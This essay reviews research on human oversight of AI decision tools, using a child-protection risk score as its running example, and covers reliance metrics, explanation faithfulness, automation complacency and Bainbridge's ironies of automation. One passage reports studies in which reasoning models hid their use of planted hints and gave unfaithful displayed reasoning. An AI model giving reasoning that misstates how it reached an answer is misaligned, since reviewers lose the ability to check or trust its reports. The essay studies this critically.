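# Trust, Explanations and Perceived Ability in Human Oversight of AI

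## What a human reviewer is asked to do, and the two ways to fail

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors an automated system and can correct, override or stop it. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for it where a system's mistakes could do serious harm. The reviewer is the person who oversees a system's outputs, whatever their job title.

According to *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024), effective oversight reliably reduces the risks that the system would otherwise pose. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also asks for a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Both standards concern results, so a reviewer who approves everything meets neither, even if the system is usually right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for organising oversight, separates people who check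 single decisions as they happen, people who watch for trends across groups, and people who judge whether a reported problem is real. Most experiments on trust and explanations simulate the first of these roles.

Tools that score families for risk have become prominent in North American child protection agencies, according to *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026). In the county where researchers ran the field experiment *Better Together?* (2025), a caseworker's screen shows a score for every child named in a report, such as 16, 15 and 17, and displays the highest most prominently. A chart beside it shows the chance, at each score, that a child will be removed from home within two years. In a hypothetical version of this screen, the tool also gives written reasons for the 17, such as two earlier reports and a recent arrest in the household, and the caseworker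 must accept the score or change it.

If the score simply marks a family as high or low risk, four things can happen.

| | The caseworker accepts the output | The caseworker rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance: a good output is lost |
| **The output is wrong** | Overreliance: the error goes through | Correct rejection: the error stops here |

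Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. A caseworker who accepts a wrong score leaves a child in danger if the score is far too low, and sends investigators to a family that did not need them if it is far too high. Underreliance can cause either harm too.

Real decisions are more complicated than the table. When there are more than two possible answers, rejecting a wrong output doesn't necessarily correct it. A caseworker who overrides the system's mistaken 17 may replace it with an equally mistaken 5. The right answer can also be hard to define. The county's chart concerns removal from home, which is itself a decision that officials make, and nobody knows the answer when the caseworker has to decide. Experimenters avoid this problem by using cases whose answers they already know. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026),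 a review of 22 experiments, notes that researchers have mostly studied reliance in tasks with a fixed answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting the system's output.

Both failures are older than AI that can write out its reasons. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. It also mentions paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

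Researchers call two of the habits that lead people into these errors automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less because one believes it is reliable, as when the caseworker stops opening the case file because last month's scores all looked fine. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias is following an automated output instead of other available evidence, including one's own observation. For example, the caseworker reads in the file that the child's injury has an innocent medical explanation but still goes with the score of 17.

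The other way to fail is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even where the algorithm does at least as well. Many experiments have studied it. The opposite preference is called algorithm appreciation. A caseworker who rejects one score is not necessarily showing aversion, since they may have information that the system lacks.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) raises the more basic difficulty that developers build many AI systems to make better decisions than human experts, yet the organisations that use them need a human to catch the mistakes. If the system really is better, the reviewer's disagreements with it will often be her own errors. But if she therefore always defers to it, she won't catch any of its mistakes.

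### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will serve a person's goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Lee and See draw this distinction and argue that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a caseworker may distrust a score but follow it because she has other files to close by Friday.

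People sometimes rely on AI less or more than their stated trust suggests. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite research in which people said they trusted a system and then did not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural study in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgements about equally after advice from either.

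Researchers mostly measure the attitude with rating scales, on which people mark how much they agree with statements such as "The system is reliable". Everett and colleagues point out that many scales mix questions about what the system can do with questions about willingness to depend on it. A high score may therefore partly reflect perceived ability.

Reliance needs a record of decisions. The agreement rate is the share of all decisions in which the person's final answer matches the system's. For the switch rate, the person answers once before seeing the output and again afterwards; the rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person goes over to the system's answer. Where the answer is a number, researchers use the weight on advice (most papers write "weight of advice"), which *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) gives as

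$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose the caseworker reads the file and puts the family at 9. The tool shows 17, and she settles on 11. Her weight on the advice is (11 − 9) / (17 − 9) = 0.25, so she has moved a quarter of the way. A value of 1 means that the person adopted the advice outright and 0.5 that the person split the difference, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down, which would turn her 0.25 into a 4.)

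The measure is unreliable when the advice nearly equals the first estimate, because the denominator approaches zero and a trivial revision produces a huge value. For its forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) dropped cases where the two were less than five units apart and cut off values outside the range from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 could come from everyone moving halfway towards the advice or from half the people adopting it and half ignoring it. For that reason, *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* reports how often people changed their answers separately from how far they moved.

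The agreement rate is the easiest of these figures to collect and to misread. If a system is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a reviewer who accepts the 90 right outputs and rejects the 10 wrong ones has an agreement rate of 90%. So does a reviewer who accepts all 10 wrong outputs and 80 of the right ones, and rejects the other 10. The first reviewer ends with 100 correct decisions and the second with 80, which is 10 fewer than the system would get without a reviewer.

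In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked people recruited online to play a university support officer and predict whether students would graduate or drop out. The 298 who finished each judged the same 15 students with help from a simulated AI, which was right about 11 of them. They agreed with the AI in 73.3% of decisions, and 73% of their final answers were correct. Because each prediction had only two options, these figures imply that participants must have accepted roughly four-fifths of the AI's right predictions and about half of its wrong ones. The agreement rate happened to equal the AI's accuracy, so it would not have revealed this overreliance on its own.

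It also concealed how rarely participants were persuaded. Those who gave a first answer before seeing the prediction switched in only 34.7% of the cases where they disagreed with it. Much of the agreement came from the participant and the model reaching the same answer separately. Trust ratings correlated only weakly with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, at 0.25 for each, where 1 would be a perfect match. Differences in reported trust account for about 6% of the variation in either rate.

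Better measures count right and wrong outputs separately and look only at cases where the person first disagreed, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does. Raees and Papangelis describe two such measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the system's answer when they began wrong and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer when they began right and the system was wrong. Someone who always defers scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance.

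Both need a first answer, but a caseworker who sees the score as soon as she opens the file never gives one. Asking for a first answer may also change what people do. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants who answered first accepted more of the wrong predictions than those who saw the prediction straight away.

### Explanations, plausible and faithful

In this field, an explanation is anything shown to account for an output. Feature-based explanations mark the inputs that counted most, for example by highlighting "two earlier reports" in the file. Example-based explanations show similar past cases. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares these two forms and a combination of them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also write out their reasons in prose or display a chain of thought, the step-by-step text they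 produce on the way to an answer.

Any of these can be convincing without being true of the system. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose the caseworker's screen cites the earlier reports and the arrest, but a note that the parents had been uncooperative with staff is what pushed the score to 17. She might well have objected to that input, but the reasons on the screen give her no cause to object. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* cites a finding that some child-welfare tools do use a family's cooperativeness to predict risk. Jacovi and Goldberg use the example of a judge looking at a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation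 may be the worst case.

Reviewers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation seems faithful measures only its plausibility, because anyone who could see how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decides. Whether an explanation is faithful and whether it helps a reviewer catch errors therefore need separate tests.

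Displayed reasoning makes the problem worse because it looks like a transcript of thinking. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models that relied on a planted hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work showing that leading models also give unfaithful reasoning under ordinary questioning, without planted hints. For instance, a model may answer "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?".

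*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes checking a reasoning step by replacing it with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant. The paper also warns that people judge models trustworthy because their reasoning appears faithful. There is still no settled way to measure whether it is faithful. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation would be perfectly faithful and wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness.

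### Two questions, and the evidence on them

What makes a reviewer feel reassured, and does it also help her find errors? How does her checking change when she believes the machine is worse at the task than a person would be? That belief may keep her alert, or it may lead her to replace good scores with worse ones. The perceived capability gap is the difference she believes exists between the system's ability and a human's, and it may be very different from the real gap.

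Theories of explanation and attention suggest why an explanation might reassure reviewers without helping them find errors. They predict effects, but not how large those effects are. Interviews show what people want from an explanation and how they account for their own choices. They are weak evidence of what the same people would do when shown a wrong score, because trust ratings track behaviour only loosely.

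Experiments can establish causes, because researchers randomly assign who sees an explanation and know which outputs are wrong. Their weakness is how little they resemble work in a real office. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or paid online workers and 7 used a simulated AI. Many other experiments date from before 2025 and tested systems much weaker than today's, which matters a good deal for studying how able people think the AI is. Pooled analyses average the results of many experiments and show how far those results vary with the task, but they cannot correct a flaw that the experiments share.

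Observing systems in use shows how trained staff work under real deadlines, with families' lives at stake. There is seldom a comparison group or a known right answer, so observation is better at showing how often reviewers override a system than whether they were right to. A statute can establish what a reviewer must do and what its drafters assumed a reviewer could do, but other kinds of evidence are needed to show whether anyone can do it.

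## Theories of why people want explanations and why explanations reassure

In *Would You Want to Know?*, Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein think people are selective about what they find out. They describe three things people weigh first: whether the knowledge will help them act better (instrumental utility), whether it will make them feel better or worse than not knowing (hedonic utility), and whether it will improve their understanding of themselves and the world (cognitive utility). Classic economic theories hold instead that information is always worth having because it may be useful later, which implies that a reviewer would want every explanation she could get.

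In 1976, doctors told Sunstein's mother that her husband had a fatal brain tumour, and she decided not to tell him. The news would have made him miserable and could not have changed the outcome, and she may also have thought it would add little to his understanding of himself. Unlike her, someone deciding whether to seek information has to guess what they will learn.

A caseworker who reads the reasons for a score of 17 may want to decide whether to send an investigator tonight, feel more comfortable with the decision, or learn how the tool scores similar families. If she mainly wants to feel more comfortable, any reassuring explanation will satisfy her.

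In *Individual differences in information-seeking*, Kelly and Sharot (2021) tested the theory in five studies with 543 people. In the first, participants imagined that friends and family had rated them on 40 traits, such as intelligence, and said how much they wanted to see each rating. They also said how useful the rating would be, how they would feel if they saw it or never saw it, and how often they thought about the trait, which was the measure of the motive to understand. Among the 80 people with usable answers, all three motives predicted the wish to know, with weights of similar size. A model that included all three fitted the answers better than 13 alternatives. The strongest motive varied, though, and was feeling for 27.5% of people, understanding for 26.25% and usefulness for 20%, while the rest had no clearly strongest motive.

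If reviewers resemble these participants, many of them do not open an explanation mainly to act more effectively. But the resemblance is very uncertain, because the participants considered imaginary ratings of themselves and did not have to decide anything about another person. How often someone thinks about a trait is also a weak measure of how much they want to understand it.

In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) apply the three motives to AI and add that people misjudge all three. Users who think a system is usually right see little point in reading its reasons. Users who have worked with it for weeks assume they already know how it operates. Beretta and Rinzivillo also predict that people will avoid explanations that reveal risk, because they are too optimistic about outcomes and overestimate how bad the news will make them feel. In their example, the user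 of an AI financial planner skips the passages on limitations and assumptions because reading them would cause anxiety. A caseworker who behaved this way would read the reasons for the 17 but not open a note saying that the tool does badly with families new to the county.

Their position paper reports no experiment, and parts of the theory are hard to refute. They also expect people to ask for too many explanations, because people overestimate their power to change outcomes. Since the other bias leads people to ask for too few, almost any pattern fits the theory unless the theorist says beforehand which bias will be stronger. The prediction about risk is more specific, and researchers could test it by offering reviewers both the reasons for an output and a list of the system's known failures, then recording which they open. The prediction may hold better for the financial customer, whose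 own savings are at stake, than for a caseworker whose job is to look for problems and who might welcome a warning as grounds for overriding the score.

Golman and colleagues, in *Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, explain avoidance differently. They argue that news draws attention to its subject, so knowing something affects people more than suspecting it. On their account, this is why a rational person can expect to be worse off, on average, for looking, even though their beliefs already allow for both good and bad news. People therefore seek information on questions they like thinking about and avoid it on questions they don't. Golman and colleagues treat curiosity as a separate motive, a desire to close an "information gap", meaning a specific unanswered question that has caught someone's attention.

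Explanations might calm a reviewer by satisfying her curiosity. An open question bothers her, and an answer relieves the discomfort whether or not it is correct. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) warn in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that explanations may also suppress curiosity and reinforce a mistaken picture of the system, for instance by overwhelming people with detail or making them reluctant to show their ignorance.

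### Prediction, persuasion, blame and cover

Most everyday explanations pass from one person to another and serve several purposes. Drawing on a survey of more than 250 publications, Miller (2018) concluded in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that the main purpose is learning. He cites the psychologist Fritz Heider, who held that people look for explanations to build a stable model of someone or something that they can use for prediction and control. Later research supports this view, since people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected.

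If people ask for explanations when something surprises them, a reviewer will ask about outputs that differ from her own view and accept those that match it without asking. A caseworker who already suspects a family has no reason to ask why the tool produced a 17, even if she and the tool are both wrong.

Miller also argues that people ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, often without saying what the other thing is. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. Similarly, a caseworker who wonders why the score is 17 rather than 9 may feel that "two earlier reports and a recent arrest" answers her question, but she learns little from it if plenty of families with a 9 have the same history.

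Other accounts put less weight on learning. According to Miller, Bertram Malle holds that people want explanations partly to reconcile contradictions in what they know and partly to manage social interactions, which includes changing other people's beliefs, emotions and actions. Tania Lombrozo lists persuasion and assigning blame among the functions of explanation, and notes that the explainer and the listener may have different goals. Miller points out that, for AI, if an explanation is meant to generate trust, a convincing account that is less likely to be true may sometimes work better than the real cause, even though the user wants to understand the decision. Such an explanation would reassure a reviewer without making them any better at spotting mistakes.

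Reviewers have a reason to accept explanations that don't give the real cause of a system's output, because they may have to justify their decisions to others. Miller distinguishes an explanation of how a system reached a decision from a justification, which gives reasons why the decision is good and need not describe the process. Hoffman and colleagues observe that people who rely on a simple statistical model can defend its results to executives, shareholders and regulators, but lose this ability with more complex systems. A caseworker who may have to answer to a supervisor or a court can write "two earlier reports and a recent arrest" in the file, and she can defend her decision with it just as well if the score really depended on something else.

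A person can ask for an explanation for several of these purposes at once, but different explanations would satisfy each one. She needs reasons that are dependably connected to how the tool behaves if she wants to predict its next mistake, but only reasons that sound right to whoever reads the file if she wants to protect herself from blame.

### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

Even a reviewer who sincerely wants to understand has to decide when to stop asking questions, and she will probably stop when she feels she understands. Psychologists have found that this feeling is a poor guide to actual understanding.

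Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known experiments in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants rated on a 7-point scale how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as a can opener and a zip. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and researchers have since found it in experts as well as novices.

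One possible cause is that people mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that the question "How does this work?" can mean either. Someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, a caseworker who knows which scores lead to an investigation may feel that she knows how the tool works. Simplistic explanations also lead people to believe that they truly understand something complex, a bias described in *The Flatland Fallacy*, and a short list of reasons beside a score is a very simple explanation of a statistical model.

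Rozenblit and Keil's participants, however, wrote explanations, while a reviewer reads them. Their result shows that people overestimate their understanding before it is tested and lower that estimate when they have to explain something. It doesn't establish that reading a machine's reasons raises the estimate. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* comes closer, suggesting that learners are especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, but it concerns people learning from online videos. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also count information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge.

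Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) report in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that explaining a subject oneself helps to overcome the illusion. The caseworker could write down why the family might deserve a 17 before she reads the tool's reasons. One attempt may not be enough, because Mueller and colleagues also describe "knowledge shields", arguments learners use to protect an oversimplified view from correction.

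In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains why a false feeling of understanding does harm. Nobody can investigate everything fully, so people treat the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have looked into a matter enough. Nguyen calls this feeling a "thought-terminating heuristic". Anyone who can produce the feeling artificially can get people to stop inquiring too soon. A placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but contains no information, would be an extreme case if it were enough to end the inquiry.

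Nguyen worries about hostile manipulators, but well-meaning developers could produce the same result. Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand a system, so developers who keep the highest-scoring explanations will select for that feeling. Hoffman and colleagues tested whether their satisfaction scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers gave good explanations of things such as cruise control an average score of 42.75 and bad ones 30. But the bad explanations were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements. Fluent, detailed but wrong explanations would be a much harder test.

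### When an explanation should reassure

It can still be perfectly rational to feel reassured by an explanation. What matters is how often equally convincing explanations accompany wrong answers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. Let *R* mean that the output is right, *W* that it is wrong, and *E* that it comes with an explanation the reviewer finds plausible. Then

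$$P(R \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(E \mid R)\,P(R) + P(E \mid W)\,P(W)}$$

Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time, and a plausible explanation appears with 95% of its right outputs and 90% of its wrong ones. When the caseworker sees a plausible explanation, she should raise her confidence in the output from 0.80 to (0.95 × 0.80) / (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20), or 0.81, so she has learned almost nothing from it. If plausible explanations appear with only 30% of wrong outputs, her confidence should rise to 0.93.

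The difference is clearer in a batch of 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are right and 200 wrong.

| | Plausible explanation with 90% of wrong outputs | Plausible explanation with 30% of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs with a plausible explanation | 760 | 760 |
| Wrong outputs with a plausible explanation | 180 | 60 |
| Chance that an output with a plausible explanation is right | 0.81 | 0.93 |
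| Right outputs without one | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs without one | 20 | 140 |
| Chance that an output without one is right | 0.67 | 0.22 |

Suppose the caseworker accepts every output with a plausible explanation and investigates the rest. With the figures in the left-hand column, she opens 60 files and can find at most 20 of the 200 errors, compared with 180 files and at most 140 errors in the right-hand column.

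Developers can therefore make explanations more convincing and less useful at the same time. If every output came with an explanation that the caseworker found plausible, her confidence should stay at 0.80. Any extra reassurance she felt would be unwarranted, however well written the explanations were.

She can't work out the 90% or the 30% by reading explanations. Somebody has to collect outputs whose correctness is already known, show them to people like her and count how often they find the explanations for the wrong ones plausible. The figure will depend on the reader, since a specialist may reject reasons that satisfy a newcomer. The figure is also separate from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights random punctuation whenever it is wrong, would pass this test easily, while a faithful explanation could fail it if the true reasons for the errors looked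 as sensible as those for the correct outputs.

So far the calculation counts only how plausible an explanation sounds, but an explanation can also direct a reviewer to something she can check. If the screen lists a recent arrest in the household, she can look it up and may find that the police arrested a neighbour. The calculation should then use the share of wrong outputs whose reasons are still judged correct after checking, which could be far lower than the share whose reasons sound plausible. But checking takes time, and a reviewer who already feels that she understands the score is less likely to do it.

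### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard than people

People also give plausible reasons for wrong decisions, and philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to ask more of machines. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics set an unrealistically high standard for AI, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. Zerilli and colleagues criticize a 2018 House of Lords committee report, which opposed using any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation for its decisions, even if this delayed the use of neural networks.

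Zerilli and colleagues' best argument starts from how officials explain themselves. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence and say which weighed most, but cannot observe the mental process that assigned the weights. People often mistake their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Yet nobody requires judges to explain how their brains produced a decision. Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires and explaining it by internal design. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, describing her neurons adds nothing useful. Machines can already offer something comparable to the first kind of explanation. An insurer's system, for example, can show a driver that she would have qualified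 for the cheapest tier if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night. They argue that insisting on more could keep AI out of the fields that have most to gain from it.

They still support a right to an explanation, and for sensitive work such as social services they want regular checks on performance, whether people or machines make the decisions. They would also accept a stricter standard for machines if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work Young (2022) describes, similarly think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions.

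Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to think AI should be more transparent. Philosophers who defend a stricter standard for AI have replies to both premises.

They answer that machines should be more transparent than people where feasible. Their main example is the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. The plane, a Boeing 737 Max, had an automated stability system that relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor sent a false reading of the aircraft's angle, the system pushed the nose down. Investigators most need to know that a different design could have tolerated a faulty sensor, and they wouldn't learn this from being told that the system "believed" the plane was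 climbing and "decided" to correct it. Engineers can often explain a machine's decision in terms of its design, and then change the design. Researchers can't always explain a human decision this way because they still know too little about how the brain produces beliefs and intentions. If consequential decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at reasonable cost, machines will face a stricter standard because they can be made more transparent.

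The same philosophers doubt that opaque AI is always as transparent as humans are. A neural network that recognises dogs may rely on an arithmetic combination of pixel values that does not match any human concept, in which case it has no "reason" that can be reported in ordinary language. A simplified explanation may read well but misdescribe what the network computed.

For oversight, the case for holding machine explanations to a stricter standard is stronger. Zerilli and colleagues show that the reasons people give are often unreliable, but that is a better reason to check human explanations too than to accept a machine's. If human explanations are nearly as convincing for wrong decisions as for right ones, a machine that only matches them gives a reviewer very little help in telling the two apart. Zerilli and colleagues are right, though, that too much detail defeats the purpose. A caseworker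 with many files to review could not use a full technical description of a neural network. The reviewer may need only brief facts about the design that they can act on, such as "the system relies on one sensor" for a pilot or "the score takes no account of medical records" for a caseworker.

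## Theories of how a system's perceived ability changes how closely people watch it

A reviewer who believes a system almost never fails has little reason to study its explanations or check its outputs. Psychologists who study industrial work worried about this long before machine learning was applied to child protection. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and aircraft in which a person watches automatic controls and takes over if they fail. It starts from the irony that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people with the tasks they don't know how to automate.

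People are bad at watching an automated system for failures. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm could watch instead, but someone would have to notice if the alarm stopped working. Managers could make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose skills they don't practise, so someone who has spent years monitoring may be rusty when the plant fails and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

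Training does not remove Bainbridge's deeper objection, which is that people asked to check a machine that decides better than they do have an impossible task. The computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and faster, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should prevail when the two disagree.

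### The control problem

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), who also questioned the double standard for machine explanations, apply Bainbridge's argument to machine learning in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*. They define the control problem as the tendency of people who supervise a reliable system to become complacent, over-reliant or too diffident to challenge it. They argue that giving people only the job of monitoring creates four difficulties, three of which Bainbridge had described. The capacity problem is that people can't keep up with the machine. In high-frequency trading, for example, a faulty program may make many more trades before someone diagnoses the fault. The attentional problem is that monitoring is monotonous. The attitudinal problem, which Bainbridge mentioned only briefly and later researchers took up, is that people come to assume a good system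 is infallible and stop monitoring it. The currency problem is that people lose their skills.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues focus on people's attitude toward the system in explaining complacency. Complacency gets worse when people have several tasks at once, but they argue that other tasks only draw people away from a system they already believe needs no watching. When a less reliable system replaces it, people watch more closely, and laboratory tests of failure detection generally support this. For example, a caseworker with a full queue would skip checks on a tool she thinks dependable, but still check one that made serious errors about two families last week.

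Complacency is therefore a problem with mostly reliable systems rather than visibly poor ones. It becomes harmless once a system is reliable enough, as when drivers pay no attention to an automatic gearbox. The danger is greatest just below that level, where failures are rare enough that people stop watching but common enough to hurt someone. Larger and more sophisticated systems probably make the problem worse. Drivers of highly automated cars, for example, find it hard to judge what the car can do and tend to overestimate it.

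Zerilli, Knott and colleagues don't think anyone can train this tendency away. Experts are as prone to it as novices, and briefing people about the risk does not seem to reduce automation bias. Adding a second human doesn't help either, since people who share a monitoring task tend to put in less effort. That leaves three ways to work around the problem:

- use a plainly less reliable system, which people will not trust enough to neglect;
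- split the decision into parts and automate only some of them, so that the person keeps real work to do;
- wait until the system is close to perfect, or "better than human", before using it.

Their preferred design combines the last two. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about 2 million injury claims a year and accepts about 96% of them, planned such a system in 2018. Statistical models built on 12 million past claims would approve simple claims, such as a cut that needed stitches, and pass complicated ones to staff. The system could not decline claims, so its mistakes would mostly cost the scheme money rather than deny anyone treatment. Staff would not check the automatic approvals, so they could not become complacent about them.

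Most tools that advise on whole decisions don't fit this pattern. If a system is mostly reliable and complacency can't be cured, the person watching it is not much of a safeguard, so the system has to be good enough to work without one. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues therefore advise against using a sophisticated system for high-stakes decisions unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert. They allow exceptions for some poor systems, but urge great caution even then.

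### Whether a worse system could be safer

The claim that people supervise poor systems better is compatible with the claim that organisations should rarely use them, because close supervision is only useful if it leaves fewer errors. Suppose a poor tool is wrong in 30 cases out of 100 and an alert reviewer catches 24 of the errors, while a better tool is wrong in 5 and a complacent reviewer catches 1. Six errors remain with the poor tool and four with the better one. The alert reviewer has also done far more work, and might have been able to decide the cases without the tool.

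A poor tool can still be worth having if it contributes something the person lacks. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues give the example of software that predicts reoffending from patterns no judge could find alone in very large databases. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* similarly reports that the largest gains come in complex, uncertain tasks where people and AI make different errors that can offset each other. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues worry that as such tools improve, a tired judge who used to challenge the software's predictions may gradually stop doing so without anyone noticing.

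Their rule against tools that are only somewhat better than people is harder to defend. If a reviewer accepts everything, the error rate is simply the system's. When that rate is lower than a human expert's, even a completely complacent reviewer makes fewer errors than the expert working alone. The demand for *considerably* fewer errors makes most sense for cars and industrial plants, where an inattentive person may have seconds to take control and will do it worse than someone who had been in control all along. In an office, accepting a score carelessly does not make the score less accurate. There are other reasons to require a margin over human accuracy there, such as fading skills or accuracy figures that may not hold for next year's families, but the size of the margin would have to depend on how serious these problems are.

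Zerilli, Knott and colleagues also treat "better than human" and "near perfect" as the same threshold, but one of their own examples shows the difference. They mention software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, compared with 60% for a group of 83 legal experts, and they list case-prediction software among the systems that need no human in the loop. Software that is wrong a quarter of the time can outperform experts and still leave many errors for a reviewer to correct, if she can identify them.

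The same confusion between real and perceived reliability affects catch trials, a remedy that Zerilli, Knott and colleagues find promising. Managers deliberately plant errors to keep reviewers alert, which makes a good system seem less reliable without making its real outputs any worse. Bainbridge had already rejected artificially raising the failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting the system. She described a study in which performance was worse with a computer aid, since operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues also worry that caseworkers might come to think that odd-looking cases are probably not real. For example, a caseworker who has seen a planted case about a baby with an implausible injury could take the next such case less seriously.

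### From opposition to loafing

The 2019 argument is mostly about trusting too much. *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence* (Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) puts distrust on the same scale, which runs from opposition, an extreme form of algorithm aversion, to loafing, an extreme form of complacency or automation bias. The ideal midpoint is "algorithmic vigilance". Bhatt's lecture slides, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define the positions by how many decisions a person aligns with the AI: all for loafing, most for appreciation, few for aversion and none for opposition.

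Counting aligned decisions has the same problem as agreement rates. If a system happened to be right all week, a careful reviewer would align every decision with it and look like a loafer. The single scale also combines how often someone checks with what they do when they haven't checked. Neither loafing nor opposition requires looking at the case, so a caseworker who ignores every score is no more vigilant than one who accepts every score.

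Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller think aversion and appreciation both harm performance, but that curbing aversion is likely to matter more in the longer term. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review that uses a similar spectrum, describes automation bias as often the more dangerous of the two. It gives the example of a human overseer who perpetuates or worsens the bias of a hiring algorithm. The two views can both be right, since the first is about the future and the second about flawed systems. If systems keep improving, reviewers will have fewer errors to miss and more good outputs to wrongly reject. But that argument is about averages, and a rare error could do more damage than many small ones combined.

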